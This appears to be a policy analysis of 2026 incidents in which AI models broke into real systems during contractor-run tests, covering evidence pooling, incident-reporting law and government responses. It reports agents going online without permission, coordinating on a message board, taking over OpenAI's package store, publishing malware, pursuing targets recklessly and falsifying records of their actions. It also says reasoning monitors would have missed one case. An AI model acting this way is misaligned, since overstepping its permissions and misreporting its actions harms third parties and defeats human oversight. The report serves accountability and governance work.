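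The UK institute's incident is the one that a warning could most plausibly have prevented. By July 24, Anthropic had identified all three of its incidents, including the one in which its Mythos 5 model published malware on PyPI. The next day, the institute began a test in which the same model would act against real people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The institute lists its failure to tell the agents what they could and could not do online as a possible cause. A call from Anthropic on July 24 might have led it to add such instructions or postpone the test. Anthropic's July 30 account mentions telling Irregular and the affected organisations, but not the institute. Still, the institute began the test even though OpenAI had made its announcement four days earlier.

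After the companies had been warned, secrecy no longer left them exposed to the same flaw, but it distorted the public evidence. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that on August 7 Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google had known for more than a week that it was affected. Later in August, Irregular said it had timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet commented. For about seven weeks, Google and Irregular knew that the problem had affected at least four leading companies, while the public knew of only three.

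### How scattered evidence loses its force

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a serious problem, such as a tendency of new models to attack outside systems. Three bodies each hold a piece of evidence that is three times as likely if the problem is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each body should triple its odds from 2:98 to 6:98, a chance of about 6 per cent. If the pieces are independent, someone who has all three should multiply the original odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which gives 54:98, a chance of about 36 per cent.

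Suppose that testing should stop once the chance passes 20 per cent. Each body, reasoning correctly from its own evidence, would continue testing, even though the combined evidence justifies stopping. Sharing only two of the three pieces would not be enough either, because together they give odds of 18 to 98, or just under 16 per cent.

The calculation depends heavily on the pieces of evidence being independent. Two pieces are independent in this sense if, for someone who already knows whether the problem is real, seeing one doesn't change the chance of seeing the other. If all three bodies rely on the same log file, there is only one piece of evidence, and the chance stays at 6 per cent. If the evidence partly overlaps, so that the second and third pieces each add a factor of only 1.5, the combined factor is 6.75 and the chance is about 12 per cent. Anyone who treated those pieces as independent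 would wrongly calculate 36 per cent and stop the tests because of it.

The Irregular cases show how easily this could happen. Four companies' models broke into real systems, but the same contractor ran all the test environments. The four cases are therefore little stronger than a single case as evidence that test environments in general are insecure, even though they look like separate warnings. They are closer to independent as evidence of what models do once they can reach the internet, because different companies trained the models.

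A pool of evidence must also include the searches that found nothing. Suppose that each body has a 30 per cent chance of seeing the sign if the problem is real and a 10 per cent chance if it is not, which is the same factor of three. Ten bodies look, and three see it. Each of the other seven results multiplies the odds by 70/90, so the chance that the problem is real is about 9 per cent, instead of the 36 per cent obtained by counting only the three sightings. A system that collects only alarms would therefore exaggerate the danger. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts is useful to others even though it found nothing. Unfortunately, Irregular has published a rate but no totals, describing the number of cases with words such as "several" and "a handful".

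### Counting the same thing differently

The evidence is hard to add up because the organisations that hold it categorise incidents differently. Irregular argues that its customers' disclosures are "not materially separate incidents", since they share a cause. Anthropic counts four incidents, comprising seven test runs, in its own tests alone. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared root cause does not make several events one incident. Irregular's count makes sense for someone repairing the test environment, but it leaves out most of what matters to the companies whose systems the models entered, or to anyone estimating how often models do this.

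The companies also disagree about what kind of failure the incidents were. Google said that Gemini's break-ins caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). In July, Anthropic similarly described its own cases as closer to an operational failure. But by September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it had concluded that its models disregarded signs that the targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It called both behaviours misaligned.

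Google may still be right about Gemini. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, whereas Google says Gemini stopped once it realised it had reached real companies. But Anthropic's first judgement relied largely on what the models said they believed, and overturning it took weeks of further work. Unless Google publishes a comparable analysis, outsiders can't tell whether the two companies' models behaved differently or the companies examined them differently.

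Public databases have the same problem. The OECD's definition of an AI incident requires actual harm, but its monitor does not always apply that definition. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026) labels a security flaw an incident even though the entry describes only demonstrations of it. An AI system wrote the explanation for that label. The public count can therefore include a flaw that researchers demonstrated, while three real break-ins stayed out of public view for months because a company thought it did not need to disclose them.

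### Should one body put the evidence together?

In late July, no organisation was responsible for bringing all the evidence together. AI companies had their own transcripts, Irregular had logs from several competitors' tests, and the UK institute had its own results. The organisations whose systems the models had entered had server records, but mostly had no reason to examine them.

The former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (2021 to 2025) proposes a remedy in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). The government would hold a weekly meeting of technical leaders from American AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was. Their assessment would go to one White House official with the authority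 to order more tests or convene an emergency response. This would need no new agency or law, according to the article, which points to an earlier scheme at the cybersecurity agency in which competing firms shared information about cyber threats.

The proposal addresses the problem in the worked example, because someone would see all three pieces of evidence and have the power to act on them. Asking for the most dangerous plausible explanation helps avoid overlooking it but is a poor way to estimate how likely it is, so the council would need to keep those two tasks separate. The council would also depend on what companies shared, and before July 23 Anthropic could not have shared its break-ins because it had not found them.

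### What incident databases can and cannot show

Two studies use public databases to examine how organisations monitor and respond to AI failures. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and narrowed them to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams and other deliberate misuse. They then searched the reports for keywords suggesting that organisations had taken actions that nine provisions of three legal and voluntary frameworks call for.

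Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of the incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases had brought the other 456 to light. The study found at least partial evidence of the monitoring described in the EU AI Act in 87.5 per cent of the internally detected cases, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others.

This gap is partly a result of the method. The researchers judged whether there was evidence of monitoring from keywords and from how the incident came to light, so an incident caught by a company's own monitoring was more likely to be counted as showing such evidence. Mumtaz and colleagues also acknowledge that 24 is a small number, and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. They suggest that more internal monitoring could raise the overall compliance rate from below 10 per cent to above 85 per cent, but warn against treating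 this as a causal estimate.

Monitoring can happen without leaving public evidence. On August 3, public reports still gave no sign that, six days earlier, the UK institute had caught models misbehaving in its test. The database also misses many problems that companies find and fix in private. If companies had quietly caught another 456 comparable incidents, the internally detected share would be about 51 per cent instead of 5, and nobody knows the real number. The study shows that the public usually learns about AI failures from outsiders, but it doesn't show that companies usually fail to notice them.

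*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after an AI incident. The researchers collected 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, with one news article for each entry. They used a language model to extract the reported responses, then classified those from 6,893 entries. To do this, they added categories to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, covering responses it did not cover well, such as withdrawing a product, legal action, compensation and denial. The added categories made up 37 to 42 per cent of the labels, depending on the database.

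The study gives researchers a common vocabulary for responses, including those that protect a company's reputation without reducing the danger. It cannot show whether companies act before an incident, because the language model was instructed to exclude such actions. The researchers also did not check whether companies kept their promises or whether the measures worked. A second language model checked the statements extracted from 100 articles and judged 86.7 per cent of them faithful to their source.

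Combining the three databases also brings back the problem of independence. They define incidents differently, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not remove events that appeared in more than one. These duplicates do little harm to a list of response types, but anyone using the combined total to measure how often AI fails would count some events two or three times.

### What many watchers catch

There is a good case for having several bodies monitor AI incidents. Irregular ran environments for at least four leading AI companies, which made it close to a central monitor for one kind of test, and it missed the problem for months. Outsiders helped bring several of the other cases to light. Outside researchers found the German wiki, a newspaper's questions brought out Google's break-ins, and Anthropic found the January incident while preparing files for METR. Transluce reported the attempted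 hack of the Education Department's site on the same day that OpenAI reported its agents' activity on several US government sites and said it had found no evidence of a compromise.

If each of four watchers has a 30 per cent chance of noticing an incident, and they miss things for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one notices is 76 per cent. The advantage shrinks if they all use the same methods. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact, and found that these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. If every company had relied on the same monitors, they would all have missed it.

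It therefore makes sense for organisations to monitor separately and pool their evidence. Each would search in its own way and record its conclusions before seeing anyone else's, so that an early opinion did not sway the rest. It would then add its findings to a shared record, including searches that found nothing and the origin of each piece of evidence, so that readers could spot duplicates. One named body would combine the results and decide whether they called for action. The others could read the record, publish their own findings and disagree. The weekly council would not allow this, because its proposed members are American companies and officials, and its assessments would be classified. The researchers who found the wiki would have no seat on it and could not check its conclusions.

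Companies have legitimate reasons not to share everything. Transcripts can contain victims' data and details of unrepaired flaws, which would make a central collection attractive to hackers. Anthropic has released only one transcript from its incidents, and Irregular wants organisations to agree on rules for sharing such material before the next emergency. Sharing short entries instead of full transcripts would preserve much of the benefit. Each entry could give the date, the model, the supplier of the test environment, what the model did and how someone noticed. By the end of July, such entries would have shown every participant that one supplier linked four companies, which the public did not learn until September 18.

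## What must companies report to governments, and would the rules catch the early signs?

Governments could build part of a shared record from reports companies already have to file. The European Union and California require AI companies to report certain incidents, and New York will from January 2027. But these rules mostly apply only after harm has occurred, and the warnings OpenAI had in May and June 2026 came before any known harm.

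### The European Union

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Two articles turn this definition into a duty to report. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred, normally within 15 days, but within 10 for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover general-purpose models. Article 55(1)(c) covers those "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Their providers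 must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, "without undue delay".

The Act gives no number of days for these models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
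- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

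The code's category for cybersecurity breaches is important because Article 3(49) does not mention cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the code, but a company that had not could argue that a break-in that destroyed nothing did not seriously harm property.

The code also defines near misses, but a company has to tell the AI Office about them only if they seem connected to a serious incident it is already reporting. Even then, it can leave them out of the first report.

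### California, New York and federal law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. An official analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
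- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

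A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cases of actual harm in response to opponents' concerns.

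SB 53 also requires large developers to report whether or not there has been an incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Early signs could reach the state this way, but the company decides what to assess, and the summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned the agents' message board.

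New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York, Illinois and California define these incidents identically, so New York's law will require faster reports but won't cover more kinds of incident. The governor's memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that takes three weeks to decide could still report on time.

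The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local notes, and no federal statute requires developers to report what their models do. Federal rules on securities or data breaches may cover some of the same events, but they are meant to protect investors and customers.

### Applying the laws to the events of 2026

The table applies these rules to five dates in the Hugging Face case. In every row, any report would have come from OpenAI and gone to either the EU's AI Office or the state. The California and New York columns assume that the models exceeded the laws' threshold for training compute (10^26 operations in California). New York's dates also assume that its law was in force and that OpenAI classified each event on the day it learned of it.

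| Date and event | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26: staff notice agents exchanging messages and going online without permission | Probably no report | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| June 27: responders find agents moving into OpenAI's network | Arguable; due July 2 | Doubtful; due July 12 | Doubtful; due June 30 |
| July 5: responders find that agents control the package store | Arguable, with a stronger case; due July 10 | Doubtful; due July 20 | Doubtful; due July 8 |
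| July 11: the intrusion at Hugging Face begins | Nothing due, as OpenAI does not know | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| July 20: OpenAI learns that its agents were responsible | Report required; due July 25 | Not required, according to the state; otherwise due August 4 | Doubtful; due July 23 |

Only the last event clearly required a report, and only in the EU. By then the intrusion had been over for a week. Hugging Face had no duty to report under these AI laws, because they place that duty on the model's developer.

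If OpenAI had classed the takeover of its package store as a serious cybersecurity breach on July 5, its first report would have been due the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. The AI Office could have done little in one day, but preparing the report might have helped OpenAI. The code requires an account of the chain of events, so the leaders of the July 5 response would have needed to ask what responders had found on June 27, and might then have learned about the message board.

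In California, only the deception clause could have applied. Arnold and Llerena find each of its elements uncertain. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but in July outsiders did not know whether they had tried to hide it. The test was meant to elicit hacking, so the exemption for tests of deception probably did not apply. A materially increased risk of catastrophe was the hardest element to establish, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

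Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Sixteen days later, Wijk and colleagues published evidence that some agents had falsified records of their actions. This evidence makes it easier to argue that there was deception, but an increased risk of catastrophe remains hard to prove. It also supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint about the clause, that companies only have to report an incident once they know what it means, even though the purpose of reporting is to find that out.

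### Models that never go on the market

The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026) calls this a structural gap because the most dangerous behaviour may appear while a company is still testing a model.

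*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume the Act does not cover what they keep in-house. Recital 97 of the Act offers some support, because it exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. The code of practice also commits its signatories to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life. But a recital only guides interpretation, and the code is voluntary. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were still contesting the Act's scope in October.

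OpenAI would have had trouble using this exemption for the Hugging Face attack as a whole, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and was already public. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An attack by an unreleased model acting alone could well be exempt.

SB 53 covers unreleased models because it applies to a frontier developer from the start of training, but it requires a report only if an incident involves injury or catastrophe. The EU's code covers cyberattacks that injure nobody, but the law behind it may not cover unreleased models. If an unreleased model broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, its developer might not have to report the incident under either set of rules.

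### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. It filed no formal report on a second case. Outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

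Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the Commission. TNW says the Commission confirmed receiving a report on it, while Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported it. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman on the wiki and adds that he said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. He may have meant OpenAI's report about Hugging Face, which would explain the disagreement.

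California took the view that OpenAI had nothing to report. An office spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. OpenAI has since asked for a stronger law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Why a harm trigger brings late information

A regulator that hears only about harm misses most of the events that could have warned it. For example, a laboratory's models might escape their test environment ten times a year, with a 2 per cent chance of injuring someone each time. If the laboratory had to report only injuries, there would be about an 82 per cent chance that the regulator heard nothing in the first year. On average, 49 escapes would go unreported before the first report.

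California's legislature had passed a broader reporting rule in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required companies to report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. But companies could still have disputed how much an event had raised the risk.

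A simpler rule would name the specific events that companies must report. US aircraft operators must notify federal investigators immediately of an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone lands safely. For AI, the event could be a model reaching a network or computer system that its developer had not allowed it to use. OpenAI's staff could have recognised such an event on May 26 without deciding whether it involved deception or a risk of catastrophe. With the code's five-day deadline, the first report would have been due on May 31, which was 41 days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

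### Near misses in aviation and adverse events in medicine

Aviation and medicine both collect information that would be useful even if nobody had yet proved harm or its cause.

| US system | Who reports | What they report | Protection | Approximate volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, voluntarily | Hazards, errors and near misses | NASA removes names; the regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations reported within 10 days | 100,000 a year |
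| Adverse events from drugs | Manufacturers, by law; doctors and patients, voluntarily | Harm after taking a drug, even if its cause is uncertain | A report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm | 2 million a year |
| Adverse events from medical devices | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals, by law | Deaths and serious injuries; manufacturers also report malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | A report is not an admission that the device caused the harm | More than 2 million a year |

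To separate learning from punishment, the aviation system sends reports to NASA, which cannot fine pilots or take away their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration can, but it agrees not to use the reports for enforcement except in cases of accidents and crimes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats whether reports should go to a regulator as one of the main design questions. AI companies currently report to the AI Office, which can fine them, or to an office in a state whose attorney general can sue them.

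In aviation, individuals also have a larger role in reporting, and pilots can file a short, confidential form. An engineer at OpenAI who saw the agents' messages in May had no equivalent. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. An engineer who notices something odd in a log is unlikely to be sure that it meets that standard. A confidential channel for minor oddities would be much easier to use, and people outside the team might have learned of the May 26 observation through it.

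Reporting is incomplete in both fields. In the 37 studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed in 2006, a median of 94 per cent of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Voluntary reports are therefore a poor measure of how often a problem occurs, though a handful can be enough to reveal a new kind of problem.

### Monitoring harms without a starting date

Event-based reporting suits escapes and break-ins, but not harms that continue at a low level across millions of users. For these, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, which triggers an alarm when the level of harm moves outside a set range around the expected level.

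The margin depends on how much data the company examines. Suppose it checks a million conversations a week and normally finds 600 with signs of a mental health crisis. Chance alone would typically move that count by about 24 (the square root of 600), so an alarm set three times that far above normal would go off at about 673. If a new version of the model raised the rate by 15 per cent, the count would rise to about 690 and usually trigger the alarm. If the company checked only 10,000 conversations, the same increase would raise the expected count from 6 to about 7, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

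Such an alarm detects change, but the normal level may already be unacceptable. If the company keeps updating its baseline to match recent weeks, a slow increase will never trigger the alarm. The baseline should stay fixed, and someone other than the company should set an upper limit that applies even when the count hasn't changed. Regulators could then require a report whenever the count set off the alarm or exceeded the limit, without anyone having to prove that the model had harmed a particular person.

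### Objections to wider reporting

The most practical objection is that a broad duty would send agencies too many trivial reports. Models often cheat on tests, usually with no consequences outside the test. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic, aggregated reports for most events and rapid ones for the most severe. This would cut the workload, but a quarterly summary of OpenAI's observations from April to June might not have arrived before the attack in July. It would be safer to require a prompt report the first time a company sees a new kind of behaviour, and a count of repeats in the summaries. Officials would also need the power to revise the categories as they learn which events matter.

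Companies also fear that the information they report could leak, exposing trade secrets and unrepaired security flaws. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and limits access to the summaries on internal use. But fewer people can learn from a report when an agency restricts access to it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, because the federal government may be better able to act on them. An agency could withhold the technical details and still share what kind of event occurred, which supplier was involved and whether others need to check their systems.

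Companies may also worry that their reports will be used as evidence against them. In the United States, corporations have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so any protection has to come from the reporting law. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether this will hold in practice. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could escape responsibility for reckless testing simply by reporting it. A better compromise would bar using the report itself to prove fault but let investigators establish the same facts from logs and witnesses.

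Penalties for failing to report also have to be large enough that companies are better off reporting. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the law counts as a large developer. The EU can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a penalty for failing to report known problems also gives companies a reason not to look for problems, unless the law separately requires them to monitor their models.

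The last objection is that agencies may not understand the reports they receive. California's reports go to an emergency management office, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for providing no systematic way to verify compliance. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see SB 53 as a first step and call for a stronger evaluation system and fuller information on serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena would add investigative powers and outside auditors. If agencies lack the expertise to interpret them, earlier reports might achieve little. On June 27 OpenAI's own on-call staff let the run continue, and an official reading a two-sentence summary of the same finding would have been even less likely to stop it.

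## What did governments do after the incidents of 2026?

From OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 to December 5, members of the US Congress introduced several bills, state attorneys general opened investigations, California sued OpenAI, and the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Congress did not pass a law on frontier AI.

These responses put very different amounts of pressure on a company. A speech or a voluntary pledge creates no legal duty. An inquiry can force a company to hand over documents, and enforcement can lead to penalties or a court order. A bill changes the rules for the whole industry, but only if it passes.

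| Date | Days after disclosure | Response | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | 2 | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed law | Start of drafting unclear |
| July 23 | 2 | FRONTIER Act | Proposed law | Draft from June |
| August 3 | 13 | 15 state attorneys general ask OpenAI to keep its records | Inquiry | Existing law |
| August 20 | 30 | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | Inquiry | Existing law |
| September 24 | 65 | Australia's prime minister criticises OpenAI | Talk | None needed |
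| September 29 | 70 | White House and AI companies sign a joint commitment | Voluntary pledge | New |
| September 30 | 71 | California subpoenas OpenAI | Inquiry | Existing law |
| October 4 | 75 | President Trump announces an AI task force | Executive action | New body |
| By mid-October | About 85 | European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | Inquiry | AI Act of 2024 |
| November 16 | 118 | California sues OpenAI | Enforcement | Existing law |
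| November 19 | 121 | House members outline the SAFE AI Act | Proposed law | New |

The subpoenas, the Commission's questions and the lawsuit all relied on powers that governments had before July. The new measures were bills, a pledge and a task force.

### What Washington had done before July 21

The US government took its most forceful step before the attack on Hugging Face. In early June, President Donald Trump ordered officials to set up a classified process for testing what frontier models could do in cyberattacks. Companies could give the government access to their models 30 days before release, but the order ruled out a mandatory licence. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) traces the government's change in approach to April, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities.

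Later that week the government imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the public version with safeguards, because Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. Around the same time, according to OpenAI, officials asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, which became widely available on July 9.

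This was proactive, since officials intervened over a weakness in a safeguard without waiting for a disaster. But they were concerned with what customers might do with a released model, and delaying the public release did not make OpenAI's own tests of the model safer. Two days after GPT-5.6 Sol's wide release, copies that OpenAI was testing with some safeguards switched off joined the attack on Hugging Face.

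### Two bills in two days

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Officials could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

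An official with this power could not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI did not know about it until a week after it ended. The duty to maintain a working off switch might have helped more, because OpenAI needed hours to start shutting down its agents on July 19.

The second bill of July 23, the FRONTIER Act, was well under way before the disclosure. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on June 4 that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft could affect three state laws on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act turned the draft's section on frontier models into a separate bill. The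 official summary from Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), is dated July 21 in its file name, which suggests that the text was nearly finished when OpenAI made its announcement.

The original FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to register with the Commerce Department, undergo a yearly independent audit and report critical safety incidents. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the sponsors had cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours since June. The bill's text, published by Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act*, counts "loss of control" of a model as an incident even if no one is killed or injured. California's SB 53 counts it only if it causes death or injury, so the federal bill would have been much more likely to cover the Hugging Face attack.

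The sponsors still used the incident to argue for the bill. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, a release from Trahan's office, Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin pointed to a model that had broken out of its testing environment "just this week". By late August, Democratic co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for new language on containing models and a September committee session to amend the bill, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

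### The stalled autumn session

House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, said AI companies could regulate themselves and warned that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senate leaders were negotiating their own bill but had not published it.

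On September 29, Democratic Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Under the bill, described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable standards and get access to new models at least 45 days before release. Companies would report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

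Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much power, and that a federal standard also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws. His objection was enough to stop the bill that day, but it does not show how many senators would have voted for it.

Democrats made more proposals in October. Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

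### The bills on the table in December

Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, launched a caucus on AI safety and innovation on November 19. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the founders cited the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The caucus plans to bring developers, experts and officials together to brief members after an incident. It has no power to investigate or regulate, but it could help members understand the next incident faster.

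*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that existed by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status | Who would examine models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Democratic bill | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
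| MONITOR Act | Democratic bill | Independent organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. It would have the government test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. The internal testing matters because a licence required only at release would not have covered the research model that led the Hugging Face attack. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, much like those against Hugging Face.

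The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is delay. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the Act had become law on December 5, most of it would not have applied until June 2028, nearly two years after the attack.

In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers before the newly elected members took their seats in January.

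### The White House

In mid-September, Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call. Two weeks later he hosted the heads of several AI companies, and together they signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and says it may eventually make sense to turn the commitment's steps into law. When reporters asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump said it was because they're "outstanding people."

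On October 4 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

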